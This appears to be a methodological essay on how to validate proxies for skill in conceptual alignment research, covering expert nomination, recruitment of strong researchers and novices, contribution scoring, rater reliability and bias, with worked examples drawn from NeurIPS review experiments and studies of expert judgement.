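The case for trusting reputation is that colleagues see work that leaves no public trace. They know who found the flaw in a draft that was never published, and whose objections tend to hold up a month later. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives some support to this view. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, wrote it with Gary Klein, who had long studied where it succeeds. They report that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking peers. Firefighters, for example, might say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. Such judgements can separate very good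 decision makers from mediocre ones with equally long careers, which a seniority rule cannot do.

But Kahneman and Klein also require evidence that the consensus reflects successful performance. Firefighters can see how much of the building burned down, whereas a conceptual alignment researcher's colleagues usually have only their own opinion of the argument.

Experience in this field may not produce skill. Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuitive skill develops when the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen and people have had enough opportunity to learn those cues. Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions. The environment for long-range political forecasting isn't regular enough, and Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated and experienced experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. People's confidence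 doesn't show whether the conditions hold, because a mistaken intuition can feel as compelling as a skilled one.

Conceptual alignment research probably meets these conditions for some skills and not for others. Someone who publishes an argument may hear within days that a step does not follow, and can often see that the critic is right. Years of this probably make them better at noticing bad steps. Someone who chooses a research direction may wait a decade to learn whether it helped, or never find out, and meanwhile learns mainly which directions colleagues approve of.

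Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise, and they think most professionals have it. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, a researcher could be strong on LMCA, where people rate critiques, but not on a proxy where people choose between research directions. The investigator should therefore ask nominators about the specific skill the proxy is meant to measure, not about a researcher's general standing.

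Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his unwashed hands gave them the disease. If senior researchers decide by hunch which alignment projects get funded, the projects they favour will produce more papers, and their judgement will look better than it is.

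*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether experts' reputations among their peers predicted their accuracy on questions with known answers. In six workshops, 123 experts from fields such as epidemiology, ecology and biosecurity rated how well they expected one another to do, and then each answered between five and ten factual questions from their field. Ratings rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlations between ratings and accuracy before discussion ranged from 0.39 in the expected direction to 0.22 in the opposite direction, and none was statistically significant.

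The results support reputation as a predictor of accuracy slightly more than they appear to. Four of the six correlations were in the expected direction, and the average, weighted by the number of participants, is about 0.18. Participants also answered too few questions to measure their accuracy well, which weakens any observed correlation with it. But even a true correlation of 0.4 would leave 84% of the variance in accuracy unexplained.

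In two of the study's workshops, most participants did not know each other and had heard each person speak for only about a minute, yet their ratings of one another agreed well with self-ratings (correlations of 0.68 and 0.85). Agreement about who is good is therefore weak evidence that anyone has observed the skill, so a nomination should cite a specific argument or exchange that shows it.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* has similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The 18 people recommended by other participants did not clearly outperform those recruited through conferences, advertisements or professional networks. People with at least one publication were somewhat better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

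All of these were questions of fact. Colleagues may more easily see who is good at judging arguments, because they can follow the reasoning themselves. That is a reason for some optimism about nomination, but nobody has checked whether this is true for alignment researchers.

### Professional philosophers and irrelevant details

Academic philosophers are probably the closest large profession to conceptual alignment researchers. They evaluate arguments for a living, mostly without experiments, and their reputations depend on the opinions of other philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training protects people from being swayed by irrelevant details. They found that the order in which moral puzzles appeared changed philosophers' judgements about as much as it changed those of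 two comparison groups.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two versions of the trolley problem in random order. In one, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, saving the five requires pushing someone into the boxcar's path or dropping them into it through a trapdoor. Participants rated how good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale.

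The participants then chose between a safe option and a gamble in response to a disaster. For one disease expected to kill 800 people, the safe option saved 200 for certain, and the gamble had a one in four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, though both versions described the same outcomes.

Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

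| Share choosing the gamble in the first disaster they read about | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Described as deaths | 79% | 83% |
| Described as lives saved | 32% | 43% |
| Difference due to wording | 47 points | 40 points |

The philosophers were no more resistant to the wording than the other academics, and the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Order also affected the ratings. Across all participants, 24% rated pushing and switching as equally bad when the switch came first, and 45% did when the push came first. Among the philosophers who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases alike was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not shrink either effect. The main comparisons had a 95% chance of detecting even a small advantage for philosophers, so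 a small sample is not a good explanation for the failure to find one.

Personality, like order and wording, can be an irrelevant influence on judgement. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that it still predicted the judgements of philosophers with verifiable expertise on free will.

These experiments measure whether someone's verdict on a puzzle case is stable. They don't show that philosophers are no better than anyone else at philosophy, because a person with unstable verdicts may still be good at noticing a gap in an argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Rating critiques is closer to what Kuhn tested. A proxy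 that consisted only of appeals to intuition would be closer to the trolley problem, and strong researchers might have no advantage on it.

A known-groups study should give each participant the items in a different random order and use identical wording for both groups. Otherwise, effects of order or wording could be mistaken for a difference in skill.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

An investigator who distrusts reputation can look at how people judge, even when nobody knows the right answers. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, start from two things that an expert judge must do, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond similarly to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS) is a ratio of the two:

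CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

To calculate it, the investigator has someone rate each item at least twice. Inconsistency is the average variance between repeated ratings of the same item. Discrimination is the variance between the items' average ratings, multiplied by the number of times the person rated each item. People who rate at random usually score around 1 on a long test.

In the invented example below, four people rate three critiques out of 10, and rate them again a week later.

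| Rater | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 3 | 6, 4 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 0, 4 | 7, 3 | 6, 10 | 18 | 8 | 2.25 |
| Chloe | 3, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dev | 9, 7 | 4, 6 | 3, 1 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Ana's average ratings are 2, 5 and 8. Their variance is 9, and doubling this gives 18. Each pair of her ratings has a variance of 2, so her index is 18 divided by 2, or 9. Ben has the same averages but changes his mind more between sittings. Chloe is as consistent as Ana but hardly distinguishes the critiques.

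Dev has the same index as Ana but ranks the critiques in the opposite order. Perhaps he prefers long critiques, and the first is the longest. The index doesn't show whether Ana or Dev is right, since a person can get a high value by steadily applying any standard, even a bad one. A low value is more informative, because a person who can't give the same critique a similar rating twice is unlikely to be judging it well.

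In two studies by Weiss and Shanteau, the index distinguished experts from non-experts. The investigator should not use it to choose the strong group, because screening the researchers but not the novices for consistency could itself produce a difference in proxy scores. The investigator should instead calculate it for everyone afterwards from a few repeated items. If the nominated researchers are no more discriminating or consistent than the novices, there is reason to doubt either their reputations or the rating task. Arguments are easy to remember, so the repeats should come at least a week later. People should be compared only on the same items.

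### Who agrees to take the test

Strong conceptual alignment researchers are scarce, and preparing the study disqualifies some of them. Suppose nominators identify 60, but 10 write the answer keys and another 10 have already discussed the items. To recruit 12, the investigator has to persuade 30% of the remaining 40 to spend most of a day on something like an exam.

No one seems to have published refusal rates for a test like this in alignment, so the reasons people would decline are partly guesswork. Some researchers will be too busy. Others will think that proxies of this kind are misguided, and they may belong mostly to one school of thought. A low score would also embarrass a well-known researcher far more than a novice. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, only one of 124 participants refused to let the organisers use their estimates, which is encouraging, but all of these people had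 already agreed to attend.

Refusals matter when the people who decline would have scored differently from those who accept:

error in the group's average = share who decline × (average of those who accept − average of those who decline)

If 70% of those invited decline and would have scored five points lower, the observed average is 3.5 points too high. If the best researchers decline because they are too busy, the observed average is too low. The investigator can still learn something about the missing scores. Some people who refuse seven hours will agree to 15 minutes, so it is worth offering them a version with two or three items. The investigator can also compare the public work of those who accepted and those who declined.

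Promising confidentiality should reduce refusals. But in a group of 12 well-known people, a table listing each person's score next to their age and employer would identify most of them. The investigator should publish individual scores without those details, or publish only group results.

The easiest way to find 12 strong researchers is to recruit at one organisation. Colleagues have often read the same drafts and argued with each other for years, so their scores are weak evidence about researchers elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists heavy reliance on convenience samples among the threats to generalising from a study.

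Counting nominations doesn't solve this problem, because larger schools of thought have more members voting. Barchard and Russell, in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, show the same effect in test scoring. When the answer key is whatever most people answered, members of smaller subgroups are at a disadvantage. If 70 of 100 nominators belong to one school and mostly name each other, the top of the list will come from that school even if researchers in the smaller schools are just as good. Fixing the number of places for each school in advance prevents this.

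### Novices and the groups in between

Novices are usually students, although anyone with almost no experience of alignment research can be one. Students are younger than the strong researchers, know less of the vocabulary, and may care less about the result. On average, they may also be weaker at reasoning in general, because alignment organisations select for it. The reputation rules can widen the age gap. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* warns that conventional criteria for expertise often favour older people, and often men.

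One response is to match each strong researcher with a novice of similar age, education and fluency in English, preferably with a degree in a similar subject. Motivation is harder to match, but people who have signed up for an introductory alignment course and not yet started it are likely to care about the subject.

Whether to match on reasoning ability as well is less clear, because the skill may consist largely of reasoning well in general, as Carlsmith's account of conceptual research suggests. Suppose strong researchers outscore ordinary novices by 20 points and outscore novices with equal reasoning scores by 8. The 8 points reflect what the researchers have beyond general ability. The other 12 may be a large part of what makes them good, so they are not necessarily an error to remove.

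Matching on a short reasoning test also tends to pair researchers with novices of slightly lower true ability, because some of the novices who score unusually high will have been lucky on the day. For a small study, it seems better to match on education, give everyone the same reasoning test, and report the scores.

An intermediate group helps separate skill from familiarity with the field. These could be people with six months to two years in the field who have not yet earned a reputation for conceptual work. Someone can learn the vocabulary and read the main papers within months, while judgement presumably takes longer to develop. If the intermediate group scores about as high as the strong researchers, the proxy is probably measuring familiarity.

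Contrast groups resemble strong researchers in some respects but lack experience in alignment. For example, strong machine-learning engineers know how models work and are used to difficult technical problems, and academic philosophers know how to assess an argument. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cognitive abilities, took a related approach by testing high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers, with 12 people in each group. The table shows how an investigator might interpret the results if strong researchers have already outscored the novices.

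| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The intermediate group matches the strong researchers | Familiarity with the field raises scores |
| Engineers match them and philosophers don't | Technical knowledge raises scores |
| Philosophers match them and engineers don't | The proxy measures skill with arguments in general |
| Both contrast groups match them | General ability or education raises scores |
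| Strong researchers outscore every other group | Skill specific to alignment, or agreement with the people who wrote the key |

The proxy may still be valid if philosophers match the strong researchers on it. Conceptual alignment research may mostly require skill with arguments, in which case philosophers new to the field would be good at it with a little background. It would be more worrying if the engineers did as well as the strong researchers on items meant to test skill with arguments.

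### Time, pay, prior exposure and AI assistance

Most published guidance on human baselines concerns comparisons between people and AI models, but much of it also applies to known-groups studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, how they were recruited, and how they performed. A known-groups study should report all of this separately for each group.

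Both groups need the same time limit, long enough for them to reread their answers. Recording how long people take would show whether one group simply worked harder. *AwarenessBench* told participants to expect the test to take at most five hours and to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes, which is sensible for any test of this length.

Equal pay does not guarantee equal effort, because a fee that seems generous to a student may mean little to a senior researcher, who takes part out of interest or as a favour. Paying both groups the higher rate, with the same bonus for good answers, is expensive but leaves less doubt about who was trying. The investigator should also describe the study to everyone in the same words, because people who learn they are in the novice group may give up or try unusually hard to beat the experts.

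The strong researchers may have already read the published LMCA items or the blog posts behind them, which would give them an unfair advantage over the novices. The simplest remedy is to use new items. If that is impossible, participants can say after each item whether they had seen it before, and the investigator can score the test with and without the items they recognised.

Familiarity with a topic may sometimes make researchers' judgments worse. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports that researchers' forecasts were slightly less accurate for studies in their own specialty (average error 0.61) than for other studies (0.52), though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers were also more optimistic about work in their own area. A strong researcher asked to rate a critique of their own agenda may have the same weakness,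 so it is worth recording which items touch on a participant's work.

Some background reading would help novices with vocabulary. For *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid each of 24 human experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting a task. The experts then worked under the same computing and time budgets as the models, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best human attempt on each task as their baseline, which sets a demanding standard for AI models, but a known-groups study needs every participant's score.

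Studies differ on whether participants may use AI tools. *AwarenessBench* banned AI tools and search engines but allowed calculators, pen and paper, and electronic dictionaries for academic terms. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) disabled copying and pasting but let its 424 online participants use AI tools, provided they did not rely on them exclusively.

A known-groups study should ban participants from using AI, because it tests whether the proxy measures the person's own skill. Suppose novices would average 60 without help, strong researchers 80, and an AI model 78. If a third of the novices copy the model's answers, the novices' average rises to 66 and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned AI use as a threat to comparing groups, as well as differences in how well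 the groups follow the rules on AI. Telling participants not to use AI is unlikely to be enough when they work at home. Supervised video sessions are better, and afterwards the investigator can ask about AI use and promise that an honest answer won't affect pay.

### A recruitment plan for 12 strong researchers and 12 novices

The plan below assumes a test of 50 short LMCA-style critiques, with answer keys from at least two schools of thought. Before sending invitations, the investigator writes down the rules and names three schools of thought to recruit from.

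| | Strong researchers | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People with nominations from two researchers, at least one of them at another organisation | People with no alignment job or publication and under 20 hours of reading in the field |
| Where they come from | Lists by 12 nominators, four from each school | People who have enrolled in an introductory alignment course but not started it |
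| Who cannot take part | Anyone who wrote the answer keys or discussed the items | The same |
| How to choose among them | Invite people in random order within each school until four from each accept | Match one novice to each strong researcher on age, level and subject of degree, and fluency in English |
| How many to approach | About 40, if 30% accept | About 60, to find 12 good matches |

Each nominator lists up to ten people who are unusually good at judging conceptual arguments, and for each one describes a piece of work or an exchange that shows it. Nominators can't name themselves, but they can take the test if others nominate them, because they don't see the test items. Inviting nominees in random order keeps the group from consisting only of the most famous ones.

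Recruiting the strong researchers first makes the matching possible. Testing should wait until both groups are ready, or at least alternate between them, so that both groups take the test under the same conditions and in the same months.

Each person attends three supervised sittings with breaks. The first hour covers a short introduction to the field and practice with the rubric. Rating the 50 critiques takes five hours, at six minutes each. In the final sitting, at least a week after the first ratings, participants spend another half hour rating five of the critiques again for the CWS index. A reasoning test and a vocabulary test take the remaining half hour, for a total of seven hours per person. At $150 an hour for everyone, the 24 participants cost $25,200, before any bonuses or payments for nominating, screening and writing the keys.

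If there is money for a third group, the most useful addition would be 12 people with six months to two years in the field, because comparing strong researchers with matched novices does least to rule out familiarity with the field as an explanation for the results. Academic philosophers would be the next most useful group.

The investigator may run out of people to invite before 12 strong researchers have accepted. If only nine accept, it is better to test those nine and report the smaller number than to relax the rule to fill the last three places.

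## Scoring a researcher's conceptual contribution

Labelling people as strong researchers or novices is enough to compare the two groups, but estimating how much of the variation in contribution the proxy explains requires a contribution score for each person.

The raters should not have written the proxy's answer key. If they had, researchers who share their taste would do well on both measures, and the two would be correlated even if neither had much to do with skill. The raters also should not see anyone's proxy results.

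### Four ways to build the score

Raters can judge a fixed set of each person's past works without knowing who wrote them, or judge new work that everyone writes under the same conditions. They can also estimate how much each person has influenced the field. Colleagues who know how the work came about can divide the credit for it.

| Method | Joint work | Unpublished advice | Ideas whose value appears late |
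|---|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings of past works | Raters can score a paper but can't tell who contributed what | Missed | Mostly missed, unless the works are several years old |
| New work under standard conditions | Everyone works alone, so people who think best with collaborators score too low | Missed | Missed |
| Retrospective judgements of influence | Credit tends to go to the best-known author | Captured only where raters happen to know of it | Captured for older work |
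| Credit divided by informed peers | Captured | Captured if the people who received the advice report it | Captured only as far as peers can see today |

For ratings of past works, each researcher submits the same number of pieces, perhaps five, so that a long publication list doesn't raise the score by itself. Novices have nothing to submit and all score 0, so this method can't distinguish among them.

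The rating scale can hide the contributions that matter most. Suppose raters give one researcher's five works 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and give each of another researcher's five works a 5. The first researcher averages 3.6 and the second averages 5, although the work rated 10 may have changed the field and be worth more than the other nine together. A scale from 1 to 10 can't represent a difference that large. Raters could instead say how many typical papers in the field they would give up to keep a particular one.

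Retrospective judgements are better at recognising ideas that took years to catch on, but they put researchers new to the field at a disadvantage. Citations are easier to collect than expert opinions, but the two may not agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up 414 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted seven years earlier. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they also traced, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This may underrate the reviewers, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

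Dividing credit is the best way to deal with joint work, provided nobody sets their own share. Suppose Eva, Farid and Grace wrote a paper. Eva says Farid contributed twice as much as Grace, Farid says Eva contributed three times as much as Grace, and Grace says Eva contributed one and a half times as much as Farid. These reports are consistent and give Eva 50% of the credit, Farid 33% and Grace 17%. Real reports will often conflict, and the size of the conflict is a useful measure of how much to trust the shares.

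The same approach can cover unpublished advice. The investigator asks each researcher to name people whose comments changed their work and to say what changed. Requiring a specific change makes it harder for friends to give each other unearned credit.

Even well-informed people disagree about merit, however. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution, and co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers roughly a third of the time (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

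### Research ideas before and after execution

If everyone writes something new, novices and strong researchers can be scored on the same scale. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used this method to compare people with an AI system, and most of its design would work for comparing people with each other. In the study, 49 natural language processing researchers had ten days to write a project proposal on prompting language models. Each chose one of seven topics and filled in a template with sections for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. Each received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals.

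The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write proposals on the same topics. 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each proposal came from. On average, they rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones (5.64 out of 10, against 4.84).

Participants spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals, and 37 of the 49 thought of the idea on the spot. On average, participants ranked their idea in about the top 43% compared with ideas they had worked on. A single proposal written on request therefore shows what a researcher's ordinary ideas are like. If most of a researcher's contribution comes from one or two exceptional ideas, a single proposal will miss them.

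The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues randomly split each proposal's reviewers in half, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to two machine learning conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. Some of the difference may be because each proposal had only two to four reviewers, but a proposal also gives reviewers less information than a finished paper.

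Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned proposal. People had written 19 of the proposals and the AI system had written 24. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper of at least four pages, and 58 reviewers who did not know the source of the ideas wrote 181 reviews of the results.

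| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score as a proposal | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Average overall score after execution | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Change | −0.63 | −1.98 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Ratings fell significantly more from proposal to finished project for the AI ideas than for the human ones. That finding concerns a 2024 model, but the correlations matter for any contribution score based on proposals. Reviewers' ratings of a proposal were almost no help in predicting reviewers' ratings of the finished project. The samples are too small to rule out a useful relationship. With 19 human ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Noisy ratings at both stages would also make any relationship look weaker than it is.

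Reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work, or said that everything depended on the results. Almost all reviewers of finished projects considered how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the proposal reviewers had overlooked.

Conceptual research has no empirical results that could show a reviewer was too optimistic about an idea. The nearest equivalent is an exchange with a critic. Participants could write out the whole argument, receive written objections from someone who knows the subject, and reply. Raters would then judge the complete exchange. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that people can evaluate an argument more easily alongside the existing arguments and theories it responds to.

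For a first study, the best main score for the strong researchers seems to be ratings of five of their past works, with peers dividing the credit for joint ones. Everyone, including the novices, could also write one new piece to be scored. The investigator should keep the two scores separate, because someone who contributed a great deal ten years ago may write an ordinary piece today.

### How often two review committees disagree

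Whichever option the investigator chooses, the score depends on experts' opinions of the research. The NeurIPS experiments are among the largest tests of how well such opinions agree. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, sent about 10% of the submissions to two committees with separate reviewers. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the committees which papers were in it.

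| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Some disagreements were over borderline cases. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if papers that one committee marked as borderline count as agreement when the other committee's decision was close. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

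The committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or spotlight and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that choosing papers to highlight also involves judgements such as how broad their appeal is.

Scoring contributions requires the same kind of distinction, because the strong researchers have presumably all done good work and the investigator needs to identify whose is exceptional. Raters of purely conceptual work also have less to anchor their judgements than reviewers of NeurIPS papers, which mostly contain experiments or proofs. The investigator should therefore expect agreement to be no better than for NeurIPS papers, and possibly worse.

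### How many raters a score needs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how reliable a single rating is. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the works themselves, as opposed to differences between the raters. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 review scores into three parts with the following model:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's severity + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

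The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Dividing 1.28 by the total gives an ICC of 0.46. If the investigator first corrects for severity, the 0.24 is removed from the total and the ICC becomes 1.28 ÷ 2.55, or 0.50. A study should report which version it uses, because a severe rater lowers only the uncorrected ICC.

An average over several raters is more reliable than a single rating. The part that all raters share stays the same, while the rest shrinks in proportion to the number of raters. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has

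reliability = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* explains that test designers use it to predict how reliable a test would become with more questions. It can also predict how reliable scores would become with more raters.

| Number of raters | Reliability if one rater has 0.3 | Reliability if one rater has 0.5 |
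|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A single-rater reliability of 0.3 is a realistic assumption. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, averaging the scores of four raters raises it to 0.63, and passing 0.8 takes ten raters.

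The NeurIPS results point to a similar figure. Cortes and Lawrence regard their estimate of 0.50 as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees. But each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers, and if a single reviewer's reliability were 0.50, the formula would give a correlation of 0.75 between averages of three. Working backwards from 0.55 gives a single-reviewer reliability of 0.29 at most, and the 2021 correlation gives 0.31. The estimate of 0.50 may be higher because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other and the model counted the resulting agreement as shared quality.

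The formula also assumes that any extra raters are like the ones already on the panel. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of a study in which parents rate their own child. Calculating the reliability of five parents would be futile, because the child has only two. Conceptual alignment has more than two qualified raters, but anyone who wrote the answer key or is taking the test has to be excluded, and the tenth person recruited from those who remain may know much less about the subject than the fourth.

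Adding works can help more than adding raters. The formula describes the reliability of a score for one work, but the investigator wants a score for a person, whose works vary in quality. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, a study of doctors' ratings, points to generalizability theory as a way to handle both sources of variation at once. In an invented example, differences between researchers make up 20% of the variance in single ratings, differences between works by the same researcher make up 10%, and differences between raters make up the other 70%. A single rating of a work then has the same reliability as before, 0.3. If a researcher submits m works and k different raters judge each one,

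reliability of the researcher's score = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1/m + 0.7/(m × k))

| Works per researcher | Raters per work | Ratings per researcher | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.78 |

An investigator who collects ten ratings of one work learns a lot about that work but much less about its author. Five works per researcher, with four raters each, seems a reasonable target. Scoring 12 strong researchers this way would take 240 ratings. Reviewers of Si and colleagues' finished projects spent an average of 52.5 minutes per review, so 240 ratings at that pace would take 210 hours. At $150 an hour, they would cost $31,500, which is more than testing all 24 participants on the proxy would cost.

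### Biases that averaging does not remove

Averaging removes errors that differ from one rater to the next. If every rater overrates the same famous person, adding raters makes the average look more certain without correcting it.

| Bias | Symptom in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the author | Raters who guess the author correctly score a work differently from raters who don't | Remove names and links, ask raters to guess the author, and repeat the analysis without the correct guesses |
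| Halo from reputation | A rater's scores for originality, correctness and importance rise and fall together, most of all for well-known authors | Have raters score one quality at a time, and give each rater only one work per author |
| Preference for one's own school | Each school's raters score its work higher than other raters score the same work | Use equal numbers of raters from each school for every work |
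| Style and length | Longer or more polished works score higher, and rewriting a work changes its score | Set a word limit and put all works into one style |
| Differences in severity | A rater's average is well below other raters' average for the same works | Correct for each rater's average, or have everyone rate everything |

Removing names will not fully hide who wrote past works, because raters will have read many of them. Since a well-known work may be both better and easier to recognise, the investigator should compare the scores a work gets from raters who recognised it with the scores it gets from raters who did not. If every rater recognises it, this comparison is impossible, and the only remaining protection is to use raters from outside the field or to rely more on new work.

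Halo, where a rater's general impression shapes every score, is a separate problem from recognition, because a rater can identify the author and still judge each quality on its merits. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, where reviewers did not know the authors, novelty and feasibility scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so reviewers were not basing every score on one general impression. However, the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and only weakly with feasibility (0.10). A rater asked only for an overall score may mostly report how exciting the work is.

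Raters' preference for their own school is easy to confuse with a real difference in quality between schools. Suppose raters from school A give A's works an average of 7 and B's works an average of 5. If raters from school B do the same, A's works may be better. If they give A's works 5 and B's works 7, each school is favouring its own. As with answer keys, an investigator who uses raters from only one school can't distinguish these cases. Si and colleagues took the simpler precaution of never assigning reviewers an idea from their own institution, but in conceptual alignment a school of thought may span several organisations.

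To hide style, Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same way, and one of them checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts trying to tell human proposals from AI ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Proposals also need a length limit, since the AI ones averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Rewriting is riskier for conceptual work, where an argument may depend on the exact wording of a definition, so the author should approve the rewrite before anyone rates it.

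A reviewer's severity is the easiest bias to correct, but correcting it helps least. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, severity accounts for only 9% of the variance in scores, whereas reviewers' individual opinions account for 46%. Si and colleagues corrected for severity by comparing the average scores each reviewer gave to human and AI ideas, since a harsh reviewer would lower both averages. A reviewer's severity can also change during a study. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, with lower confidence and higher scores.

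### Why discussion can raise agreement without raising accuracy

Having raters discuss their disagreements makes their ratings more accurate if somebody misread the work or missed an objection. Discussion can also make raters agree because they defer to whoever is most senior or most confident.

Suppose a work deserves a 5 and four raters give it 3, 4, 6 and 7. Their average is correct. They then discuss the work, and the rater who gave it a 7 persuades the other three. Now all four agree, but their average is two points too high. If one rater persuaded the others on every work, the ICC would be 1, but the average would reflect only one person's opinion. Its reliability would be 0.3, compared with 0.63 for four independent raters.

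Cortes and Lawrence illustrate the same problem with two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would always agree but would often be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence add that some inconsistency may be useful, because it keeps committees from all rejecting the same kind of paper.

To test whether discussion improves the ratings, the investigator can split each work's raters into two panels that never talk to each other. If discussion removes mistakes, the panels' averages should move closer together. If it only spreads one person's opinion, raters will agree more within each panel, but the two panels will not agree more with each other. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the committees barely rose, from 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews to 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the papers. In TASTE, discussion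 alone also did not increase researchers' agreement with the opposite pair.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the disputed parts of a scoring rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with human raters. People might respond differently to a clearer rubric, but this result is a reason to test a new rubric on more than whether raters agree with each other.

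Investigators can also produce agreement by choosing which raters to keep. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed 103 datasets of rated arguments and found three whose creators had excluded raters for disagreeing with the others. Only 24 of the datasets included each rater's individual scores, so for the rest nobody can check whether a minority of raters saw something the majority missed.

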